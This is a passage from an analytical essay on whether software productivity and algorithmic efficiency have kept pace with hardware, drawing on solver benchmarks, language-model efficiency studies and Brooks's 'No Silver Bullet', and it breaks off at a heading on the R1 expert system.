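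The largest sample suggests no recent productivity growth. QSM, which sells tools for estimating software projects, has data on more than 10,000 business projects completed since 1980. In QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development*, productivity peaks in the 1990s, falls, and is then essentially flat from 2000. QSM's *Has Software Productivity Declined Over Time?* examined 1,000 business systems completed between 1996 and 2011 and found that function points per person-month had also fallen.

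QSM and Reifer disagree about productivity in the same decade, probably partly because they count reused code differently. Reifer counts a reused line as 0.15 of a new one, so a program with 10,000 new lines and 100,000 reused lines counts as 25,000 lines, while QSM would count only the 10,000 new ones. The average project in QSM's data also delivered about a third as much new and modified code in the 2010s as in the early 1980s, and QSM finds that smaller projects are less productive. In the Finnish data, size has hardly any effect on productivity for new software, so it is unclear how much of QSM's result the decline in project size explains.

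In the economist William Nordhaus's estimates (*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, 2007), the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard unit of computing power fell by a factor of about 345,000 between the 1980s and 2000–2006. His figures for each decade are medians of the machines he had data on, and other estimates of the fall are smaller. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* used his earlier figures to put the improvement in the 1980s and 1990s at tenfold every four years, or 78 per cent a year. Coyle and Hampton found that the performance of ordinary processors rose about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2022, and that the fall in the cost of computing slowed only after the mid-2010s.

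| What grew | Source | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function points per hour | Premraj and colleagues | 1978–94 to 1997–2003 | 2 to 3% |
| Lines of code per month, commercial | Reifer | 2000 to 2010 | 2.8% |
| Lines of code per month, defence | Reifer | 2000 to 2010 | 1.6% |
| QSM's productivity index | QSM | Since 2000 | About 0% |
| Computing power per dollar | Nordhaus | 1970s to 1980s | 33% |
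| Computing power per dollar | Nordhaus | 1980s to 1990s | 110% |
| Computing power per dollar | Nordhaus | 1990s to 2000–06 | 83% |
| Processor performance | Coyle and Hampton | 2000 to 2022 | About 23% |

Even the slowest of these hardware rates is about eight times the fastest software rate. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, or grew by 12 per cent a year. That is about four times the rate the Finnish and American studies found, but still well below the hardware rates.

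### Do the measures miss most of the progress?

Kurzweil replied to Lanier that users chose to use the extra speed for features. This is also a good answer to Wirth, who considered overlapping windows inessential, though most people turned out to want them. It is a weaker answer to the productivity figures, because function points already include many new features.

Reuse is a more serious problem for those figures. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks argued that the growth of a mass market was the most profound long-run trend in software engineering, since selling n copies of a program in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by n. In 1960, the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. Buyers of $50,000 office machines in the 1980s could not, so they bought a ready-made package and changed their payroll procedures to suit it.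 This gain would not appear in any of the project studies, because the buyers no longer had a programming project to measure.

Over 20 years, the 3 per cent annual growth measured by the studies multiplies output by 1.8, while the 23 per cent growth of the slower hardware trend multiplies it by 63. For software to have kept up with even that trend, its true improvement would have to be 35 times what the studies measured. This is believable for some jobs. A shopkeeper can now use a standard package to set up an online shop in a day, when in the 1990s it might have taken a team of programmers several months.

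But copying software helps only after someone has written it, and forecasts of human-level AI are about when it will first exist. AI developers can reach that date sooner by reusing existing operating systems, compilers and mathematical libraries, but they still have to write the parts that do not exist yet.

Brooks also thought that people were comparing software with the wrong thing. He considered hardware's fast progress the anomaly, rather than software's slow progress, because no other technology in history had improved a millionfold in price and performance within 30 years. Growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year is about normal for output per hour in a rich economy. Wirth offered part of the explanation: most of the gain in hardware came from better ways of manufacturing copies of a design, whereas software is all design and its copies cost almost nothing. On this view, we should compare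 programmers with the engineers who design chips rather than the factories that make them. This comparison is fair to programmers, but it doesn't help a hardware-driven forecast. If AI needs both hardware and software, slow growth in either one delays it, even if that growth is normal.

The third premise is therefore well supported for business and defence software from about 1980 until AI coding tools arrived. Programmers' measured productivity grew by between 0 and 3 per cent a year. The true rate was probably higher, but it is very unlikely to have matched hardware's. The evidence is much weaker for AI itself, because the studies mostly cover systems such as payroll, insurance and weapons control. AI researchers may need to write relatively little code, and their progress may be limited instead by how long it takes to find a method that works. These measures would also miss the discovery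 of a method that needs a thousandth of the computation.

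## Have better algorithms matched faster hardware?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by running an old and a new method on the same task and the same machine, so that any speedup comes from the algorithm. If the new method finishes in a tenth of the time, the algorithm has improved tenfold. For simple methods, they can count the steps on paper instead.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, give the extreme example of finding which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. In 1977 Ulf Grenander's first method needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 Kadane had a method that needed about n. For a million numbers, the work fell from 10¹⁸ steps to 10⁶, a trillionfold gain in five years. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would need about 80 years to match it. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting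 point, and Grenander's first method tried every possible run.

### From 82 years to one minute

The best-known comparison comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make with limited steel and machine hours.

In *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) described a production-planning problem supplied by the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. Over those 15 years, processor speed grew by about 58 per cent a year, while the algorithms doubled in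 speed every year.

*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes what appears to be the same problem, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Robert Bixby, who helped found two companies that sell solvers (programs for problems of this kind), ran three versions of the CPLEX solver on one Pentium 4 computer. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, so the factor for algorithms was measured. The 82-year figure appears to have been calculated: 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000, to allow for the slower computers of 1988, is 81.6 years.

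Grötschel's problem is probably not typical, though. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) thought it very likely that the problem was chosen to show a large speed-up. In Bixby's wider study of linear programming from 1987 to 2001, machines and algorithms each contributed a speed-up factor of about 1,000. The factor from algorithms was about 40 times as large for Grötschel's problem.

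Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells solvers, designed and analysed a 21-year solver benchmark and had an incentive to show progress. They also note that his test stopped each run at a time limit, which made the early solvers look faster than they were and so understated the gain.

### Solvers since 2001

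Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) made a later comparison in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. For each problem, they ran the fastest of several old solvers and the fastest of several new ones on a modern computer. To measure the hardware separately, they ran the same old code on a Pentium III and on the modern computer. They tested both linear programs and mixed integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send.

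| Problems | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's production plan | 1988 to 2003 | 1,000 times | 43,000 times |
| Linear programs in general | 1987 to 2001 | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| Linear programs in general | 2001 to 2020 | 20 times | 9 times |
| Mixed integer programs | 2001 to 2020 | 20 times | 50 times |

Algorithms for linear programming therefore kept pace with hardware until about 2001 and then fell behind. Bixby also saw little progress in these algorithms after 2004. Algorithms for mixed integer programs stayed ahead, but both kinds of gain were much smaller than in the 1990s.

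The averages for 2001 to 2020 cover only problems that both generations could solve. In one standard collection of 240 mixed integer problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues declined to turn this into a speed-up because the result would depend on the time limit chosen. Counting each failure as taking the full time limit gives an overall gain of 37 times with a one-hour limit and 335 times with a one-day limit. Adding a penalty for failures can raise the gain above 8,000 times.

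Faster machines would not have helped the old solvers much with these problems. Only 14 of the test problems took the old solvers between two hours and a day, so a computer 12 times as fast would have brought just those 14 under two hours, and the rest needed better methods.

### Samples that include the failures

We need a sample that includes failures to know how much algorithms usually improve, because a famous success shows only how much they can improve. Grace looked at six areas: satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems like Grötschel's, and machine learning. Where she could separate gains from algorithms and gains from hardware, those from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large. Chess programs, for example, had improved by about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware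 seemed to account for around half of this.

Grace's figures for satisfiability vary with how the problems were chosen. In competitions, where the organisers set the problems in advance, solvers improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year. Researchers who picked the problems afterwards found much faster progress. Grace advised readers to treat many such estimates as optimistic, including some of her own, because she had looked for areas where progress was easy to measure.

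In a later test of satisfiability solvers, twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, according to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

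Sherry and Thompson studied the broadest sample. They went through 57 textbooks and listed every problem the writers considered important, which gave them 113 families of algorithms. A family contains all the known methods for one problem, such as sorting. They then searched the research literature for each method that reduced the number of steps in the worst case, and compared the yearly improvement with the growth in processor performance from 1978 to 2017.

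| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement per year in the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

Nearly half the families hardly improved at all, even on large problems. Some already had the best possible method, and others may have attracted little attention. Another 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. These were mostly problems whose first methods took exponential time, meaning that each added item multiplies the work, until someone found a method whose work grows much more slowly. PCAST's claim that algorithms have vastly outpaced processors "in many areas" is therefore true of only a minority of problems. In the median family, algorithms improved faster than hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items.

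Hardware also improved far more steadily than algorithms. On average, an algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first method. Each was a sudden jump, and jumps became rarer after the 1970s. A forecaster who extends a smooth curve for algorithms is relying on many separate discoveries to average out into steady progress.

Sherry and Thompson counted only exact methods, which guarantee the right answer. Neural networks give approximate answers, so the survey is useful evidence about computing in general but weak evidence about AI.

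### Why larger problems gain more

The gain in the table rises with problem size because a better method usually makes the work grow more slowly. For example, one method of sorting n items takes about n² steps, while a better one takes about n × log₂ n.

| Items (n) | Steps with n² | Steps with n log n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 50,000 times |

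The discovery is the same in both rows, but it is worth 500 times as much on the larger problem. A user with a small computer may never have a problem that large. When hardware improves and people take on bigger problems, they gain more from existing algorithms. We therefore cannot fully separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms, even in ordinary computing.

### The falling cost of training AI

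In AI, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the computation needed to train a network to a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image classifiers and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

Ho and colleagues did the same for language models by statistical means. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which a model's error in predicting text falls as its number of weights (N) and its amount of training text (D) grow:

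error = A / N^α + B / D^β

They estimated the constants A, B, α and β from the data. They assumed that each year of research had the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed amounts, and estimated those amounts too. Because training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, the result can be expressed as computation saved. The computation needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.4 times for a doubling every two years.

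Extrapolating the trend across 2014 to 2023 implies that algorithms improved about 22,000-fold, but no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Ho and colleagues also warned that some methods might work only for large models. They found that developers increased training computation about a millionfold over the same period, and that this increase accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance.

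More recent estimates disagree widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gives a published range of 3- to 60-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) is near the low end. It uses the price of running models that anyone can download and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for this kind of estimate. The threefold estimate is close to Ho and colleagues' figure, but the agreement may be partly luck, because one is for running models and the other is for training them.

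The estimate of 60 times per year comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It examines how little computation later developers need to match a level that someone has already reached. The figure is a subjectively weighted average, and the median of the same data is 16. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on text that stronger models wrote, so they may progress faster than developers at the frontier.

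The research group Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that algorithmic progress is very fast but nobody knows the rate well. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may also come from better training data rather than better algorithms, in which case "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for it.

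### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a small modern language model, replaced its parts with older versions, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the computation. All of them together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so their effects partly overlapped. Including published estimates for changes they had not tested raised the total to only about 76 times.

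Most of the missing gain depended on size. In 2017 researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which largely replaced an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating both curves to the computation typically used for a notable model in 2023 gives a gap of several hundred times.

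The second invention whose benefit depended on model size was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more training text. It reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 in large models, but by little in small ones. With all other improvements included, the reconstructed efficiency gain for a typical notable model of 2023 was 3,360 times. The two inventions account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. For a model trained with a millionth of the computation, the gain may be only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law delivers in ten years.

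Gundlach and colleagues also showed that correct measurements of the same models can produce a trend with one baseline and none with another. If a developer invents nothing new and only trains a larger version of the same kind of model each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM of equal performance grows by 63 per cent a year. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so there is no measured progress.

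These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the total a lot. The experiments also left out training data and everything invented after 2023, including models that reason at length before they answer. The finding that gains were small in small models is better supported, because Gundlach and colleagues measured most of those gains directly.

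### Is software progress independent of hardware?

Many AI forecasts treat algorithms as a separate source of progress that would continue at the same rate even if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues write this assumption as C = A × T, where C is an AI system's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computation used to train it. Doubling A then doubles C, whatever the value of T.

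To show what dependence on scale could mean, they replace this with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T. Suppose A and T are both 10, so C is 100. If researchers raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, C is still 100, because nobody has the computing power to use the better algorithms. If T then rises to 100, C rises to 10,000. Under this formula, if computing power stopped growing, better algorithms would soon stop helping too.

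Hardware may also limit how quickly people discover algorithms. Hanson suggested in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* that there may always be plenty of decent ideas, most of which need too much computing power to explore until computers improve. A University of Chicago team later reviewed the history of language models for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the largest advances had taken large amounts of computing power to develop and validate. An idea that helps only large models can show no benefit in a test that uses little computing power.

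But the past may exaggerate how much algorithmic progress depends on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it had stopped, they might have looked for methods that help small models. The dependence also doesn't hold in every field. The best new solvers for mixed integer programs search far fewer possibilities, so there is less work to split among the extra processor cores on modern chips.

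For language models, then, the evidence suggests that software progress depends partly on hardware. This supports hardware-driven forecasts, since more computing power has made existing algorithms more valuable and new ones easier to find. But it also makes those forecasts more fragile, because a slowdown in hardware would probably slow software progress too.

### Faster programs and slow programmers

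Algorithmic progress is a good answer to Wirth's complaint about slow programs, at least for heavy computation. In solvers and neural networks, better software multiplied the gains from hardware, although bloat may have used up much of the extra speed in programs like text editors.

Algorithmic progress does not answer the complaint about slow programmers. A test of it compares two finished programs, not how many people worked on the better one or for how long. CPLEX could have become 43,000 times faster at one task even if its programmers wrote no more code per hour than before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown by about 140 per cent a year since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, though research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 per cent. A laboratory that more than doubles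 its staff every year could make rapid progress without any one researcher becoming more productive.

How much this matters for AI timelines depends on whether anyone already has a method that would produce human-level AI with enough computation. Suppose such a method exists but needs 1,000 times more computation than is available. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, better algorithms alone would close the gap in a little over six years, while hardware improvements alone would take twenty if performance doubled every two years. Programmers' output per hour would then matter much less. If no such method exists yet, these rates can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because they measure how quickly the computation needed for an ability falls after some system has achieved it.

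## Why did Brooks expect no rescue from AI or automatic programming?

The fourth premise of the software argument, that no tool will soon make programmers much more productive, rests mainly on *No Silver Bullet*. Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, compared software projects to werewolves, which in legend only a silver bullet can kill. A project can seem harmless, he wrote, and then run late, go over budget and produce something faulty. Managers wanted a silver bullet that would make software costs fall as fast as hardware costs.

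### What Brooks predicted

Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would improve productivity, reliability or simplicity tenfold within a decade. A tenfold gain in ten years requires growth of about 26 per cent a year, but the studies of programmers' output found at most 3 per cent.

Brooks did expect the improvements already under way to produce a tenfold gain together, if people worked at them consistently. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* (Brooks, 1995), he reviewed the first nine years after that forecast and found that no single method had produced a tenfold gain. The consultant Ed Yourdon had seen people become five times as productive with workstations and better tools, but Tom DeMarco, also a consultant, had seen no organisation reach a tenfold gain even with every new technique combined. Brooks admitted that his forecast for the combination now looked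 too optimistic.

The essay also makes a stronger claim with no end date. Brooks thought the nature of software made it unlikely that any invention would do for programming what the transistor did for hardware, and he thought programmers' output would never double every two years. Critics of AI forecasts need this stronger claim because the forecasts cover several decades and the dated prediction extended only to 1996.

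### Essential and accidental difficulty

The stronger claim depends on Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental work. Essential work is deciding what a program must be and do, including its data, algorithms and how its parts fit together. Accidental work is expressing that design in a programming language and making it run on a real machine. Brooks took the terms from Aristotle, and "accidental" means incidental, not happening by chance. In a payroll program, deciding what to pay someone who changes jobs in the middle of a month is essential work, and hunting for a missing bracket is accidental.

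Brooks listed four properties that make the essential work hard: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility. Software is complex because hardly any two of its parts are alike. A tall building repeats the same floor many times, but a programmer who needs the same thing twice writes one subroutine and uses it twice. A larger program therefore has more distinct parts, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Physicists can often work with a simplified model that ignores details, but a payroll program that ignores details pays people the wrong amount.

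Conformity means that software has to fit institutions and other systems, such as a tax code, that many people designed without a common plan. Programmers can't expect these to follow simple principles, as physicists can hope nature does. Software also has to keep changing, because users of a successful program want it to do new things and the program usually outlives the computer it first ran on. Finally, software is invisible. An architect can spot a contradiction on a floor plan, but a program has no shape in space, and drawing it takes several overlapping diagrams, such as one for the order of steps and another for the flow of data.

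Brooks argued that the great advances of the past had all removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which spare programmers from writing individual machine instructions, had raised productivity at least fivefold. Time-sharing gave programmers results quickly, so they no longer forgot details of their work while waiting. But each advance had a limit. For example, people cannot notice any improvement in a computer's response time below about a tenth of a second.

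### The arithmetic of a tenfold gain

If a share f of all the work is accidental and a perfect tool eliminates it, the job takes 1 − f of its former time, so productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The last column of the table shows how much faster the essential work would also have to become for a tenfold total gain.

| Accidental share (f) | Gain from removing all of it | Speed-up of essential work still needed |
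|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 5 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | None |

A tool that helps only with accidental work cannot bring a tenfold gain unless such work takes up at least nine-tenths of the total. In 1995 Brooks put the share at half or less, which limits the gain to a factor of two. He called this figure his opinion "and that is all", and said that measurement could in principle settle the question. But he had seen no critic claim that the share was as high as nine-tenths.

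Brooks applied the same reasoning to faster computers. A machine ten times as fast would shorten some tasks, such as compiling, but programmers would still spend most of the day thinking. This matters for hardware-driven forecasts because it implies that better hardware does little to speed up the writing of software, though that follows only if programmers do all the thinking.

### Two meanings of AI

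Many people in 1986 expected AI to be the silver bullet. Brooks answered them with a distinction from the computer scientist David Parnas. "AI-1" is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. "AI-2" is a specific set of techniques in which programmers study how experts solve problems and write down the experts' rules of thumb.

Parnas complained that AI-1 did not name any particular technology. He said that people stop calling a program AI once they understand how it works, and that most of the methods were each specific to one problem. Brooks agreed, noting that speech recognition had little in common with image recognition. He could not see how either would make much difference to programmers. Speech recognition might let someone dictate a program instead of typing it, but he thought the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not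 saying it".

This was a fair description of AI in 1986, but it is no longer true. Researchers designed the Transformer for translating text and now also use it for images, speech and computer programs. Brooks's point about dictation still holds, but only for AI that helps people express a decision they have already made.

Brooks took AI-2, or expert systems, more seriously. An expert system keeps its rules separate from the general program that draws conclusions from them, so people can correct the rules without rewriting the program. Brooks imagined one that advised programmers on testing. At first it would suggest common causes of a fault, much like a pilot's checklist. Its suggestions would become more specific as its builders added rules about the structure of the software under test. The main obstacle would be finding experts who knew why they did things and could explain it, which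 builders of real expert systems also had trouble doing.

Brooks thought such advisers could give beginners the benefit of the best programmers' experience, which would be "no small contribution". He also wrote that the difference between great and average designers approached a factor of ten, so a tool that closed the whole gap would come close to the gain he had ruled out. He avoided this conclusion because he believed that teachers and tools could spread good practice, but that great designs came only from great designers.

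### Automatic programming and its three conditions

Automatic programming means having a computer write a program from a statement of the problem. By 1986 people had been anticipating this for almost 40 years. Parnas called the phrase a "euphemism" for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. In the 1950s, for example, people used it for early compilers, which still needed a programmer to spell out the solution. Parnas argued that programmers nearly always have to specify the method, not just the problem.

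Brooks knew of a few exceptions. Some tools could generate a sorting program to order, and others could take a differential equation, assess it and choose a way to solve it. He found that these applications shared three properties:

1. A few parameters are enough to describe the problem.
2. There are many known methods of solving it.
3. Extensive analysis has produced explicit rules for choosing among the methods.

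Sorting has all three properties. A user needs to state little more than the number and size of the records and what to sort them by, and textbooks explain which method suits which case. A hospital's booking system has none of these properties, and Brooks wrote that it was "hard even to imagine" how anyone could extend the technique to ordinary software.

*Splitting the Difference* (Shapiro, 1997), a history of disputes in software engineering, describes a trade-off that helps explain the difficulty. The more knowledge of a particular task a tool contains, the more it helps with that task and the less it suits others. A sorting generator contains a lot of this knowledge, while a general programming language contains very little.

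Language models have largely escaped this trade-off. They write many kinds of program from descriptions in plain English, although no short list of parameters describes those programs and nobody has written rules for choosing the solutions. They learned from a vast number of existing programs, a route Brooks did not consider. He was probably right about why the generators of his day worked, but he wrongly assumed that any broader technique would have to work the same way, and his only evidence was that he could not think of another.

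### Why proofs would not remove the hard part

Brooks expected formal verification to be very important for software such as the core of a secure operating system, but it took so much work that people had verified only a few substantial programs. He added that proofs can contain mistakes, so programmers would still have to test their software.

His most serious objection was that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose the specification for a payroll program requires it to pay everyone on the last working day of the month, and nobody has thought about employees who leave on the tenth. The program can meet the specification exactly and still pay those people almost three weeks late. Brooks thought arriving at a complete and consistent specification was the hardest part of the job. AI systems that write proofs have weakened his objection about labour,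 but a faulty specification causes the same trouble when an AI writes the proof.

### Software that is "grown, not built"

Brooks expected steady progress from methods that addressed the essential work. The most radical was to buy ready-made packages instead of building software, as buyers of office machines did for payroll. Spreadsheets went further by letting people who could not program do jobs that had once needed custom software.

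For software that people had to write, Brooks recommended early prototypes because clients do not know what they want and cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. He also recommended Harlan Mills's proposal to develop software in small steps. Programmers would start with a system that ran but did nothing useful, then gradually replace its dummy routines with real ones. Brooks compared this to how nature produces the brain, which is "grown, not built". He found that student teams could produce much more complex programs in four months this way.

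AI researchers now often describe neural networks in similar words, because a network acquires its abilities during training. But the programmers Brooks described still designed and wrote every part. He called the brain "powerful beyond imitation", which is almost the opposite of Kurzweil's view that engineers would copy it region by region.

Brooks's last recommendation was to find and develop great designers as carefully as companies develop managers. He observed that the systems with passionate fans, such as Unix and Pascal, were each designed by one person or a few people.

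### Harel, Cox and the replies

Brooks considered David Harel's 1992 paper "Biting the Silver Bullet" the most careful analysis of his essay. Harel objected to the essay's sharp division between essential and accidental work, to its judging each proposed tool separately, and to its ten-year limit. He also asked readers to imagine that the essay had appeared in 1952. By his account, programmers at that time struggled to write programs of 100 or 200 lines, and their failures and delays on such programs shrank tenfold over the next 25 years. The essay's argument would have led a reader in 1952 to expect no such improvement.

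In his 1995 reply, Brooks said that nobody could have made his argument in 1952, because accidental difficulties plainly took up much of a programmer's time then. He also disputed the history, pointing out that in 1952 a Univac computer was already processing the US census with a complex program written by about eight people, and that by 1957 an air defence system with 75,000 instructions was running at 30 sites.

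The first reply is good, but it means that the ceiling on productivity depends on the date and on what existing tools can do. Choosing an algorithm is essential work by Brooks's definition, yet a programmer who uses a library's sorting routine no longer has to do it.

Brooks defended the ten-year limit by arguing that people had never predicted computing well beyond a decade and that the promoters of new tools had promised quick results. He wrote that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical". Such a gain would require growth of about 6 per cent a year, which is still twice the fastest rate in the studies of programmers' output.

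Brad Cox, who sold software components, thought the silver bullet would be a change of culture. In *What if there's a Silver Bullet... And the Competition Gets it First?*, he compared programmers to colonial American gunsmiths, who made each part by hand and filed it to fit. Interchangeable parts took half a century to replace this craft and were far more expensive at first, but the US government paid for them. Cox hoped for a similar market in software, where people would buy small components as plumbers buy pumps and thermostats. In a preface to his online copy of Brooks's essay, he argued that such markets could make software improve in price and performance as physical goods do.

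Cox's own company found components hard to design for reuse, hard to document and hard to sell to programmers who preferred to write everything themselves. Brooks "enthusiastically" agreed that reuse dealt with the essential work, but in 1995 he saw much less reuse than he had expected. He estimated that a reusable component took three times as much effort as one for a single job, so it would save no work until its fourth use. Programmers also had to learn what was available, and some libraries already held more than 3,000 classes of component. Free open-source libraries later supplied much of what Cox had wanted.

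Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, later agreed with Brooks. He examined various programming methods and tools and found that each had a painful step that programmers tended to postpone. This was generally the step where they had to deal with changing requirements.

### Does the essential work need people?

Brooks was right that essential work limits the gain from any tool that leaves that work unchanged. But he assumed that only people could do the essential work, and he gave little argument for this. Nearly all the tools he examined helped a person express, check or run a design. A tool that could produce good designs itself would not face the same limit.

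Brooks came closest to defending the assumption in his reply to Steve Lukasik of the aerospace company Northrop. Lukasik had written that scientists often find order in what once looked hopelessly complex, as when they explained the behaviour of gases by the motion of molecules. Brooks replied that every detail of a program must be specified exactly, "not just statistically", and that general rules were unlikely to describe the uncoordinated work of many minds. Language models are evidence against this reply, because they learn statistical patterns from the uncoordinated work of millions of programmers, and those patterns often suffice to produce a program that runs correctly.

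Even with such a tool, somebody has to decide what the program is for. If these decisions took 5 per cent of the original effort, a tool that left them to people could raise productivity at most 20-fold. The share probably varies a lot. It should be large for a payroll system, whose requirements are scattered across laws, contracts and office habits, and smaller where a single number measures success, as when AI researchers try to reduce a model's error in predicting text.

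### The essay in the age of language models

*The mythical silver bullet*, published 40 years after Brooks's essay, says his prediction "still holds true today". Other recent writers have asked whether language models can do any of the essential work.

*No AI Silver Bullet* (2025) accepts that language models may help with accidental tasks, but argues that they cannot build complex designs unless a person outlines the solution or guides them closely. One reason it gives is that nobody knows all the requirements at the start, so a machine could only guess. Human designers also have to guess, then show the client the result and try again. The paper also argues that a great designer has a clear model of the problem, while a language model blends good and bad examples. This is a testable claim about ability. AI agents have since rewritten very large programs, but this is weaker evidence of design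 skill than it may seem, because the old program already settles most of what the new one must do.

*Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding* (2025) is more favourable, and points out that automatic programming has now spread to ordinary software, which Brooks could not imagine. It doubts that language models reduce accidental complexity, since they generate the same code that people do and users must also learn to write good prompts. This may be true of the finished program, but Brooks's arithmetic is about time, and a machine can save people time by writing equally complicated code.

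The same essay argues that language models help people find out what they need. A user describes a program, runs the result, sees that it does the wrong thing and explains what was missing. If each round once took two weeks and now takes a day, ten rounds take ten days instead of twenty weeks. This is a faster form of the prototyping Brooks recommended, so by his standard language models can speed up the essential work even when people make every decision.

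Some programmers now write a detailed specification and have a language model turn it into code. *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding* notes that this fits Parnas's description of automatic programming as a higher-level language under another name. The comparison is fair when the specification settles every important detail. When a detail is missing, a compiler would normally stop and report an error, but a language model usually fills the gap with a guess, and the user has to notice if the guess is wrong.

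## What did expert systems show about AI written by hand?

Expert systems are the best historical test of the premise that people must write an AI's software, because their builders wrote the rules by hand. R1 used hand-written rules for one narrow job at a computer manufacturer, and a later project, Cyc, used them for common sense.

### How one rule changes the others

A typical expert system has a set of rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an interpreter. The interpreter compares the rules with the working memory, picks a rule whose conditions hold, and carries out its action. This changes the working memory, so other rules may now apply. The cycle repeats until no rule applies.

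Suppose a small program puts computer parts into cabinets with four slots each. It takes the parts in the order listed and has three rules:

1. If the list has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller to the end of the list.
2. If the next part needs a place and a cabinet has a free slot, put the part there.
3. If the next part needs a place and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet.

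A customer orders a processor, two memory boards and a disk drive. Rule 1 adds a controller. Rule 2 puts the first four parts into the first cabinet. Rule 3 then adds a second cabinet, and rule 2 puts the controller in it.

The engineers then learn that disk drives overheat when they sit next to other parts, so they add a rule:

4. If the next part is a disk drive and a cabinet has two free slots at the end of its row, put the drive in the last one and block the other.

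When rules 2 and 4 both apply, the interpreter picks rule 4 because it is more specific. But in this order, the first three parts leave only one free slot, so rule 4 doesn't apply and rule 2 still puts the drive next to a memory board. If the engineers change rule 2 to exclude disk drives, the program stops with the drive unplaced, because rule 3 adds a cabinet only when no slot is free. They have to change rule 3 as well. Each rule sounds sensible by itself, but its effect depends on the other rules.

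### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

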